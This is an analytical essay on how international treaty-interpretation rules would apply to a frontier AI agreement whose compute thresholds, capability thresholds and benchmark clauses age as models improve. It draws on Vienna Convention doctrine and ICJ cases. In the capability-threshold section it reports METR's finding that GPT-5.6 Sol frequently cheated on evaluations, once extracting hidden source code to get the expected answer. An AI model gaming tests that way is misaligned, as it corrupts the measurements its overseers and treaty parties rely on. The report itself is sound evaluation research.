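# How to read a treaty on frontier AI when capabilities outgrow its terms

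## How treaties are read, and what AI agreements exist to be read

Frontier AI commonly means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Some governments and researchers want an international agreement that would limit these models or set conditions on building them. Its drafters would have to define what it covers, perhaps by an amount of computation or a list of capabilities that no model may have. They would choose those terms at one date, but AI systems change within months, so two governments would eventually disagree about whether a term covers a system that nobody had in mind at the signing. The term could be read as its drafters meant it, as the current parties agree to understand it, or as one that the drafters left open to new meaning. International law's general rules for reading treaties do not settle which of these readings to use.

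A treaty is a written agreement, whatever its title, by which states intend to bind themselves under international law. Conventions, protocols and pacts can all be treaties, but a document with a grand title may not be one if its signatories did not mean to take on legal obligations. A government usually signs a treaty first, to signal support for the text. The state becomes a party later, when the government ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force, or starts to bind its parties, once enough states have ratified it.

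### Who may interpret a treaty

Anyone who applies a treaty has to interpret it first. Dörr (2012), in the commentary *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, rejects the old maxim that clear words need no interpretation, because a reader can only tell that words are clear by interpreting them. A defence ministry, a regulator and a national court may therefore each interpret the same clause, and international law has no body with general authority to stop them.

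Some treaties create a body with the power to interpret them. The members of the World Trade Organization, for example, gave its ministerial conference and general council exclusive authority to adopt interpretations of the WTO agreements. Courts take such a body's interpretations into account. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the views of the committee set up under a human rights treaty, though it was not obliged to follow them.

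The parties, acting together, rank above any such body. The ICJ's predecessor stated in 1923 that the right to give an authoritative interpretation of a rule belongs to whoever has the power to modify or suppress it. Dörr concludes that because the parties can change their treaty by consent, they can also override a treaty body's interpretation of it. No party has this power alone, so if one announces what a clause means, the others are free to reject its interpretation.

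Few arms control disputes have gone to court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides have consented, and states seldom give that consent in advance in arms control treaties. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences referred compliance questions to a commission of American and Soviet officials. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year provides for the parties to consult each other and then for a complaint to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Litigation would also require a state to reveal intelligence, or details of its own weapons, to judges and an opponent. A dissatisfied state can usually withdraw instead, because these treaties commonly contain a withdrawal clause.

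Arguments about the meaning of an AI treaty would therefore mostly be between foreign ministries, or between a government and its legislature. Judgments would still matter because both sides would cite them. But they come largely from disputes about borders, rivers, trade and human rights, and applying them takes some care in a field where the parties are military rivals and much of the evidence is secret.

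### The Vienna rules, step by step

The rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The ICJ applies them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, and has applied them even to a treaty from 1890. The United States never ratified the Convention, but Dörr records that its administrations and most of its courts accept these articles as binding custom. The articles would apply to an agreement between the United States and China even if the text didn't mention them.

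Under the general rule in Article 31(1), an interpreter must in good faith give the treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter weighs these elements together in a single operation, with no ranking or fixed order. In practice, though, the text comes first, because interpreters presume that it authentically expresses what the parties intended.

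**Ordinary meaning.** The ordinary meaning of a treaty's words is what a person reasonably informed about the subject would take them to mean. Courts often consult dictionaries, but these are of limited help because they list all of a word's meanings without identifying the ordinary one. AI poses a more basic problem, because informed people use the field's terms differently. For example, lawmakers usually define the size at which a model counts as risky in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, while California's Senate Bill 53 reserves "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10^26. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposed treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread.

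National law offers little settled usage either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in nineteen countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. Three-quarters of the binding instruments it covers do not define general-purpose AI. The definitions appear mainly in guidance and strategy papers, where precision matters least. An interpreter looking for the ordinary meaning of such a term would find several candidates, none clearly right, so the other elements of the rule matter more than they do for a word like "river".

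**Context** covers the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes. It also covers agreements that all the parties made in connection with the treaty when it was concluded, and instruments that one party made at that time and the others accepted. A technical annex on how to test a model would count, and so would an exchange of letters at the signing ceremony if every party had accepted it.

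An interpreter prefers a meaning that serves the treaty's object and purpose, which is what the treaty as a whole is for. A familiar maxim follows, that every clause should have some effect. Governments have sometimes invoked an opposite maxim, that any doubt favours the freedom of the state, which would appeal to a government that wants to keep training large models. The ICJ's predecessor used that maxim in the 1920s and 1930s, within limits. The ICJ has never adopted it, and in 2009 the court held that a clause limiting a state's sovereign powers must be read like any other clause. Dörr considers it settled that customary law contains no such rule. An interpreter would therefore not read a promise to restrict AI more broadly or more narrowly merely because it is a restriction.

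Under Article 31(3), an interpreter takes account of (a) any later agreement between the parties on what the treaty means or how it applies, (b) later practice in applying the treaty, if it establishes the parties' agreement on the meaning, and (c) other rules of international law that apply between the parties. One state's consistent practice does not satisfy (b) if the others have not gone along with it. Items (a) and (b) matter most because they direct the interpreter to the parties' consensus at the time of interpretation. In Dörr's view, that consensus may in some cases override an original understanding that had seemed perfectly clear.

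**Special meaning.** Under Article 31(4), the parties may give a term a special meaning that replaces its ordinary one. They usually do this in a definitions article. They can also do it implicitly, but whoever relies on a special meaning has to establish that the parties intended it.

**Preparatory work.** Article 32 deals with what it calls supplementary means: the drafts and negotiating records of the treaty and the circumstances in which states concluded it. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning already reached under Article 31. They may determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. At the conference that adopted the Convention some delegations proposed to merge this article with the general rule, which would have put the records on a level with the text. They found little support. The result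 is a little awkward for anyone who wants to know what the drafters had in mind, because the papers that would show it most directly rank below the words the drafters settled on. (Article 33, the last of the set, is about treaties with authentic texts in more than one language.)

### The missing date

Suppose informed people understand "autonomous" one way in the year a treaty is signed and more broadly five years later. Both are ordinary meanings, and Articles 31 to 33 contain no rule for choosing between them.

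The gap was deliberate. In the 1950s the British jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice distilled six principles of interpretation from the ICJ's case law, and one of them, contemporaneity, tied each term to its meaning when the treaty was concluded. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the rules on interpretation for the UN's International Law Commission, included this principle in his 1964 draft. The Commission removed it because its members thought an interpreter acting in good faith would normally work out which date's meaning to use. That may have been sensible for a general code covering every kind of treaty, but it left later readers without an instruction on the point where technology causes the most trouble.

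International courts have filled the gap case by case. Dörr finds that they generally start from the meaning at the time of conclusion and make an exception for generic terms, whose content the parties expected to change. The ICJ applied the exception in 2009 to the Spanish word for commerce in an old river treaty. This approach settles less for AI than it seems to, because the exception depends on what the drafters expected, and it is hard to imagine drafters of an AI treaty who did not expect AI to change. They still may not have meant their terms to change with it, since a government might accept a limit precisely because the wording was narrow and would stay narrow.

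There are three competing ways to read a treaty term. The original-intent reading gives the term the meaning it had for the states that made the treaty when they concluded it. The current-parties reading, which rests on Article 31(3), gives it the meaning that the states now bound by the treaty agree on. Evolutionary interpretation gives it its present meaning, on the ground that the treaty's drafters allowed for the meaning to change.

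Supporters of original intent and of evolutionary interpretation both appeal to what the parties intended when they made the treaty, but disagree about whether they intended a term's meaning to stay fixed or change over time. The current-parties reading relies on what the parties agree the term means today, not on what the drafters intended, but parties in the middle of a dispute have no such agreement. Evolutionary interpretation can update a term even when a party objects, which is why it appeals to courts and worries governments.

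The kind of evidence used also doesn't determine whether a treaty is given its original or its current meaning. Later conduct and later knowledge can support either. When Botswana and Namibia disputed a river boundary set by an 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany, then the colonial powers in the region, the ICJ took present-day scientific knowledge into account to work out what Britain and Germany had intended. A government defending the original meaning of an AI treaty could likewise cite ten years of practice as proof of what everybody had understood from the beginning.

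All three are forms of interpretation, and the alternative is amendment. An amendment changes the text through the procedure set by the treaty or general law, and in most countries the change needs domestic approval much as the original did. An interpretation leaves the text unchanged and needs no new ratification, so it is faster and tempts governments that doubt they could get an amendment through. When every party agrees on a new reading, the same states could have amended the treaty, and Dörr concedes that an agreed interpretation may be difficult to tell from an implicit amendment. The difference matters most to people outside the negotiations, above all to a parliament that later finds its government carrying out a different bargain from the one it approved.

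### What exists in November 2026

No treaty in force limits frontier AI. The closest candidate for interpretation under the Vienna rules is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and its sponsors present it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It does not bind anyone yet. According to LexBlog, it takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026.

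The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. No EU member state has signed separately. Unless that changes, the missing ratifications have to come from states such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points this out in explaining why ratification of the AI convention has stalled. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the AI convention "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting a binding AI treaty before they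 have to change much at home.

Even in force, the convention would not limit what a model can do, and it contains no compute or capability threshold. The Council of Europe describes it as "essentially technology-neutral", so that it will last. Its parties undertake to keep the use of AI in line with principles such as human dignity, transparency and accountability, to assess risks to human rights and democracy, and to provide remedies. The convention excludes national defence. It also excludes research and development, except where testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, says that the neutral, principle-based drafting makes the convention more robust, but expects the exemptions to limit its effect.

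The convention's broad principles age slowly partly because they commit the parties to little that is specific. The EU's declaration on ratifying is more concrete. In it, the EU undertakes to apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which contains the definitions and numbers and which the EU can amend without asking the convention's other signatories. The convention provides for a Conference of the Parties to address questions of meaning, but the Conference cannot start work until the convention enters into force.

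The other documents of 2026 are political. The declaration from India's AI summit in Delhi in February is voluntary. The statement that goes furthest on frontier models is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched in September alongside the UN General Assembly. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in The Tribune, the leaders want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to build common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The statement uses the terms of a frontier AI treaty but is not binding. Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya are among the signatories. The United States and China,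 where developers build most of the strongest models, did not sign, nor did India, Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom.

At a summit that ended on 25 September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a US-China communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November. Within a day, the two governments were giving different accounts of whether they had also agreed on a name for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but continued to write "artificial intelligence". The Tribune observes that the two countries also have no shared definition of "incident", the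 term that determines when the channel should be used.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account the next day, in an interview covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, which is much narrower. China's state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi's proposal that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. That wording is broader and less exact than either of Bessent's statements.

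Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The three outlets reported on the leaders' talks and mentioned no separate session of the dialogue. International law recognises unwritten treaties, and the customary rules of interpretation apply to them, but nothing in these accounts indicates that either government meant to take on a legal obligation. If the two sides ever write down the Shenzhen understanding, they will need to define "major" and "involved", and the November accounts would be poor evidence of what both governments had meant by those words.

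## How the terms of an AI agreement go out of date

Drafters can write several kinds of term into a treaty on frontier AI, and each kind goes out of date differently. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which the parties ban, monitor or report a training run. A capability threshold describes something that no model may be able to do. The drafters can also name a particular test and a score.

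In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft agreement with detailed wording for such terms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing until developers can make it safe. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses.

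### Compute thresholds

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate in advance how many operations a training run will take. They also expect a numerical limit to prevent arguments about wording. The draft specifies how to count operations performed at different levels of numerical precision.

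A training run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model in 2035 than in 2025, because developers keep improving their training methods and data, which reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year. Three years after a treaty is signed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run 27 times as large, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, done with the methods of the signing date. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would match a run 216 times as large, or about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so at the sixfold rate a run that the treaty permits would come to match a run of roughly that size done with signing-date methods.

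Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the parties would have to lower the number to keep its original effect. The table shows this calculation for several rates.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth after three years, in FLOP at the signing date | Limit that would keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
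| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The last two rows are only calculations. There is no known run near 10^29 FLOP to compare them with.

Falling compute requirements also make a limit harder to enforce. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. (The version on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same limit, with a note that it is twice what the book called clearly safe.) Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so 10^24 would take nearly two years. If compute requirements fell sixfold a year for three years, the same chips could do an equivalent run in about three days.

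Researchers disagree widely about the real rate. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, using data from 2012 to 2023, estimated a factor of about three per year. The MIRI draft relies on that figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also draws on a study from 2024, gives a factor of two to six.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later arrived at six times. They used 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

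C = k log F + b

Here C is the model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues found averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of about 6. But they could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which individually give yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20 times. The full range runs from 1, which means no gain, to 50. When they followed the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

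The highest figures come from MIRI's own *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times for "catch-up" progress, meaning progress toward a level of ability that others have already reached. This rate matters to a treaty's parties because it affects how cheaply a latecomer could build a model of the kind they had banned. The estimate includes improvements made after the main training phase, which the 2024 study mostly left out. It may be too high, since developers may have tuned newer models to well-known benchmarks. A high rate also supports MIRI's case for restricting research.

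Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the uncertainty in estimates of efficiency gains to limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, some of which could change an estimate nearly tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the more basic possibility that efficiency improved mainly because training runs grew. Most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run: a switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, a treaty that stopped runs from growing might also slow the efficiency gains that would undermine it.

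The MIRI draft tries to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. If the parties complied, the compute threshold would go out of date more slowly than historical rates suggest. Scher and colleagues still expect some progress that nobody can prevent, and they worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The restriction also brings back the disputes over wording that a numerical threshold was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide which research would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence.

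Developers can also improve a model without further training by letting it work longer on each task. The draft's thresholds exclude this extra work because they count only the operations that adjust a model's parameters, the internal values that training sets. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, warns that if longer running times make models dangerous, governments may have to monitor their use as well as their training.

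A compute threshold can also end up covering too much. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a reporting duty meant for a few leading models comes to cover many ordinary ones. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They deliberately set their ban's threshold below the leading models of the time, as a buffer against better algorithms, but a government that had agreed to report only its most advanced projects might reasonably object to such broad coverage.

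### Capability thresholds

The main ban in the MIRI draft is on "artificial superintelligence", defined as an AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition should age slowly because it describes an outcome rather than a particular technology. But nobody can safely test whether an AI could achieve that outcome, which would also depend on how well people could defend themselves. The draft therefore has the parties presume that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, this makes the definition depend on the compute thresholds, so it has the same problems they do.

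"Dangerous AI activities" is a looser term. It covers anything that substantially increases the risk of someone creating a superintelligence, including early steps, and the draft allows its technical body to elaborate on and change what the term covers. Without such a body, governments would have to settle this by interpreting the text.

Drafters could instead choose a capability that testers can measure, such as how long a task a model can complete by itself. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its usual set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

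METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours but had no rule about cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal by METR's standard method and illegal by the other two. Even the standard result has a margin of error from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the treaty's limit. It is also not obvious that a treaty about danger should count cheating as failure, since a model that cheats on a test shows that it can exploit flaws.

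A treaty might well limit AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured repeatedly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

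These results also depend on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit.

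AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. These results show that a model can pass a capability threshold between two versions with the same name, which a treaty that required only one test before release could miss. The networks had no active defences, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's comparison with two years earlier, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

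OpenAI's classifications also moved quickly. The company first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level about seven months later, on 1 September. This interval is a weaker measurement than AISI's, because OpenAI applied the "High" label as a precaution and decides for itself when a model has reached a level. But if a treaty had used those two levels, its parties would have had about seven months to move from one set of obligations to the next.

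### Named tests

Naming a test in the treaty lets the parties agree in advance on the questions and the score, but tests become less useful as models improve. Ho and colleagues observe that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. On a security test named ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's figures as reported on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The test cannot measure how much more capable Astra's successors are. A clause that banned models above a fixed score on it would treat a slightly better model the same as a far more dangerous one.

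A model's score depends on the conditions of the test as well as the questions. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. The model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the game and determines what it can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

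ARC Prize considers both results valid. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. People can easily lose this distinction when they repeat the scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

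The choice of harness would be contentious under a treaty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. Two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted the higher score because it was competing for customers, but a developer trying to stay under a legal limit would want the lower one and could defend the official harness as neutral.

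ARC Prize now plans to publish two scores on ARC-AGI-3. If governments had agreed in spring 2026 to ban models that score above 80% on the test, they would have to decide by the autumn which score counted. They would also have to decide whether they had agreed to the test as it stood at the signing or as its publisher, a private body outside the treaty, later chose to run it.

### An invented treaty with two clauses

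An invented treaty makes it possible to try the three ways of reading on the same words. Suppose that three states sign it in January 2025 and that it comes into force among them. It has two operative clauses:

- Clause A bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Clause B bans the deployment of models with "dangerous capabilities". The treaty does not define the phrase, and the negotiating record discusses only biological and chemical weapons.

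Late in 2026, the three governments fall out over how these clauses apply.

**Does Clause B cover autonomous cyberattack?** A company in one of the states wants to deploy a model that can break into a simulated corporate network without human help. Most people would call that capability dangerous, but the negotiators never discussed it, and models have become much better at it since the signing. The record doesn't show whether the negotiators left cyberattack out because it did not yet worry them or because at least one government did not want to limit it.

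**Does a capability stop being "dangerous" once it is freely available?** Suppose anyone can now download a model that substantially helps with making a biological weapon. A government wants to let a company deploy another model that helps no more than the first. It argues that the deployment adds no danger, while a neighbouring government answers that the help is as deadly as ever.

A common way of measuring the danger supports the first government's position. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI models were almost five times more likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus than those with only the internet. If similar help becomes available on the internet, a model's measured effect will shrink even though the model hasn't changed. Letting the term's meaning change with the technology could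 therefore loosen Clause B for biological weapons while extending it to cyberattack.

**Can Clause A reach a run below 10^24 FLOP?** A company trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the limit. One government says the model is as capable as those the clause was meant to stop. If efficiency tripled each year for the two years since signing, the run would be equivalent to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the signing date, and if it grew sixfold each year, to 1.8 × 10^25. With no improvement, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, the run would still be equivalent to only half the limit.

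The governments could test the model instead of relying on an estimated rate, but Clause A contains no measure of capability to test it against. Unlike the MIRI draft, the treaty doesn't restrict research into better algorithms, so the company broke no rule by making its training more efficient. The company could also check before starting the run that it would stay below the only number in the treaty.

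## The case for reading by the drafters' original intent

The company that trained its model with half the permitted FLOP can argue that it stayed below the limit. Someone who reads treaties by original intent would accept this argument if the three governments intended the limit to apply as written, even if one of them now regrets it.

### Consent and credible commitments

International law has no legislature, so a treaty binds a state only because the state agreed to it. The state agreed to particular terms at a particular time, usually in return for something. If judges or the other parties can later give those terms a wider meaning, the state ends up with an obligation it never accepted. In the ICJ's 2009 judgment on the old river treaty, which Castro de Figueiredo (2015), in *Evolving Meaning*, quotes at length, the judges described the parties' common intention as "by definition, contemporaneous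 with the treaty's conclusion". (This was the case in which they nevertheless gave the word for commerce its modern meaning.)

Rivals have a further reason to want a fixed meaning. A government may refuse to sign a treaty because its meaning might change, even if nobody would ever have changed it. Suppose a government expects Clause B to cost it 10 units in lost business and to bring it 15 in security, because its rival accepts the same limit. Signing is then worth 5. But suppose an interpreter might later extend the clause to a field in which this government leads, raising the cost to 40 and the benefit only to 20, so that the clause is worth −20. If the government puts the chance of an extension at one in four, signing has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 20 = −1.25, and the government does better to stay out. With these invented numbers, it should sign only if the chance is below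 one in five.

A fixed meaning is also risky because the rival may build something equally dangerous that the old wording doesn't cover. Defenders of original intent reply that a government can plan for this when it signs, for example by insisting on a review date or easy withdrawal, but is much less able to predict what future judges will think. This reply is more convincing for Clause A, where anyone can calculate how fast a FLOP limit weakens at a given rate of progress, than for a phrase like "dangerous capabilities".

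Legislatures also have an interest in knowing what they are agreeing to. Their members vote on a text and on what ministers tell them it means. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, and a senator who votes to ban models that help make pathogens has not voted to ban models that break into computer networks. If the executive could later agree on the wider ban with foreign governments and call it interpretation, the vote would give the Senate very little control over what the country had agreed to. The Senate had this quarrel with the Reagan administration in the 1980s, over the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

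### Contemporaneity and the evidence for it

Fitzmaurice gave the principle of contemporaneity its standard wording in 1957. He wrote that a treaty's terms must bear the meaning they had, or would have been given, when the states concluded it, "in the light of current linguistic usage" then. Thirlway (2013), in *Treaty Interpretation and Other Treaty Points*, holds that a term's ordinary meaning must in principle be the one it had when the treaty was concluded, though the parties may have intended it to develop. *The Interpretation of Treaties over Time* also treats contemporaneous interpretation as the main principle but says it does not make sense in all circumstances.

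An interpreter looking for original intent begins with the text and considers what the drafters could have written but didn't. Thirlway gives the example of Nigeria, which complained that Cameroon had taken it to the ICJ without warning. The court answered that when Nigeria accepted its jurisdiction in 1965, it could have added a reservation against surprise applications, as Britain had done in 1958. By the same reasoning, the drafters of Clause A could have written "10^24 FLOP or the equivalent".

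The interpreter next looks at usage at the time, which can be found in dictionaries, technical works and other treaties. In the dispute between Botswana and Namibia over a river boundary set by an 1890 treaty, the ICJ consulted specialised dictionaries for "main channel" and assumed that the treaty's parties had meant something precise by it. The circumstances of a treaty's conclusion show what problem the states were trying to solve and what they had already agreed. Preparatory work comes last, in the supporting role that Article 32 gives it.

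### "Dispute" in the Moroccan treaties

In 1950 France took the United States to the ICJ over the privileges of Americans in Morocco, which was then largely a French protectorate. Under a treaty of 1836, which had replaced a nearly identical one of 1787, the American consul decided cases in which Americans in Morocco had "any dispute with each other". France argued that this covered only civil cases because a crime is an offence against the state, not a dispute between two people, and most modern readers would probably agree.

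In *Rights of Nationals of the United States of America in Morocco* (1952), the International Court of Justice considered what "dispute" had meant in 1787 and 1836. It looked at Morocco's treaties with France from 1631 and 1682 and with Britain from between 1721 and 1801, and found that the word, or its French counterpart, clearly covered both civil and criminal matters. It added that Morocco did not yet distinguish sharply between the two. The consul could therefore try criminal as well as civil cases between Americans.

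The original meaning was broader than the one France proposed, so a government that appeals to original intent because it wants a narrow reading may get a broad one instead.

The judges also inferred intent from circumstances. The preamble of the Act of Algeciras, a 1906 treaty on Morocco, promised "economic liberty without any inequality". Preambles often contain phrases that commit states to little, but France and Germany had expressly accepted this principle in letters of July 1905, and the Spanish and French delegates had spoken about equal treatment at the conference. One of the Act's articles also applied the principle to public services. The court concluded that the states had meant the principle to bind them, and that France had broken it by exempting French goods from import controls that it applied to American goods.

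Another part of the judgment went against the United States. Its treaty with Morocco contained most-favoured-nation clauses, which entitled it to any privilege that Morocco granted to other powers. Through these clauses it had acquired the wider jurisdiction that Morocco gave Britain in 1856 and Spain in 1861, which covered every case where one of their nationals was the defendant. Spain gave up its jurisdiction in 1914 and Britain in 1937. The United States argued that the clauses had made these privileges a permanent part of its own treaty.

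The court rejected this. It inferred from the wording and from two and a half centuries of Moroccan treaties that the parties had intended the clauses to keep the foreign powers equal at all times, so the United States could not use them to keep a privilege the others had lost. The intention dated from 1836, but the rights it gave the United States in 1950 depended on what Britain had done in 1937.

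### A maritime zone unknown in 1960

On 26 April 1960 France and Portugal exchanged letters fixing the sea boundary between Senegal and Portuguese Guinea, now Guinea-Bissau. They agreed on a straight line at 240 degrees from the Cape Roxo lighthouse to divide three named areas: the territorial sea, the contiguous zone next to it, and the continental shelf, which is the seabed beyond. Over the next two decades states added another area to the law of the sea, the exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state has the sole right to fish and other resources up to 200 nautical miles out. Senegal, by then independent, claimed that the 1960 line divided the new zone too. Guinea-Bissau replied that the agreement did not bind it and, even if it did, did not cover the zone.

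Three arbitrators decided the case on 31 July 1989, by two votes to one. The International Court of Justice's *Arbitral Award of 31 July 1989* (1991) reports their finding that the agreement was valid between the two states and had to be interpreted in the light of the law in force when France and Portugal made it. It therefore did not divide maritime spaces "which did not exist at that date". Senegal had urged the arbitrators to consider how the law had evolved, because neighbours need a boundary without gaps. They answered that including the new zone would modify the text, and that their task was to interpret treaties, not revise them.

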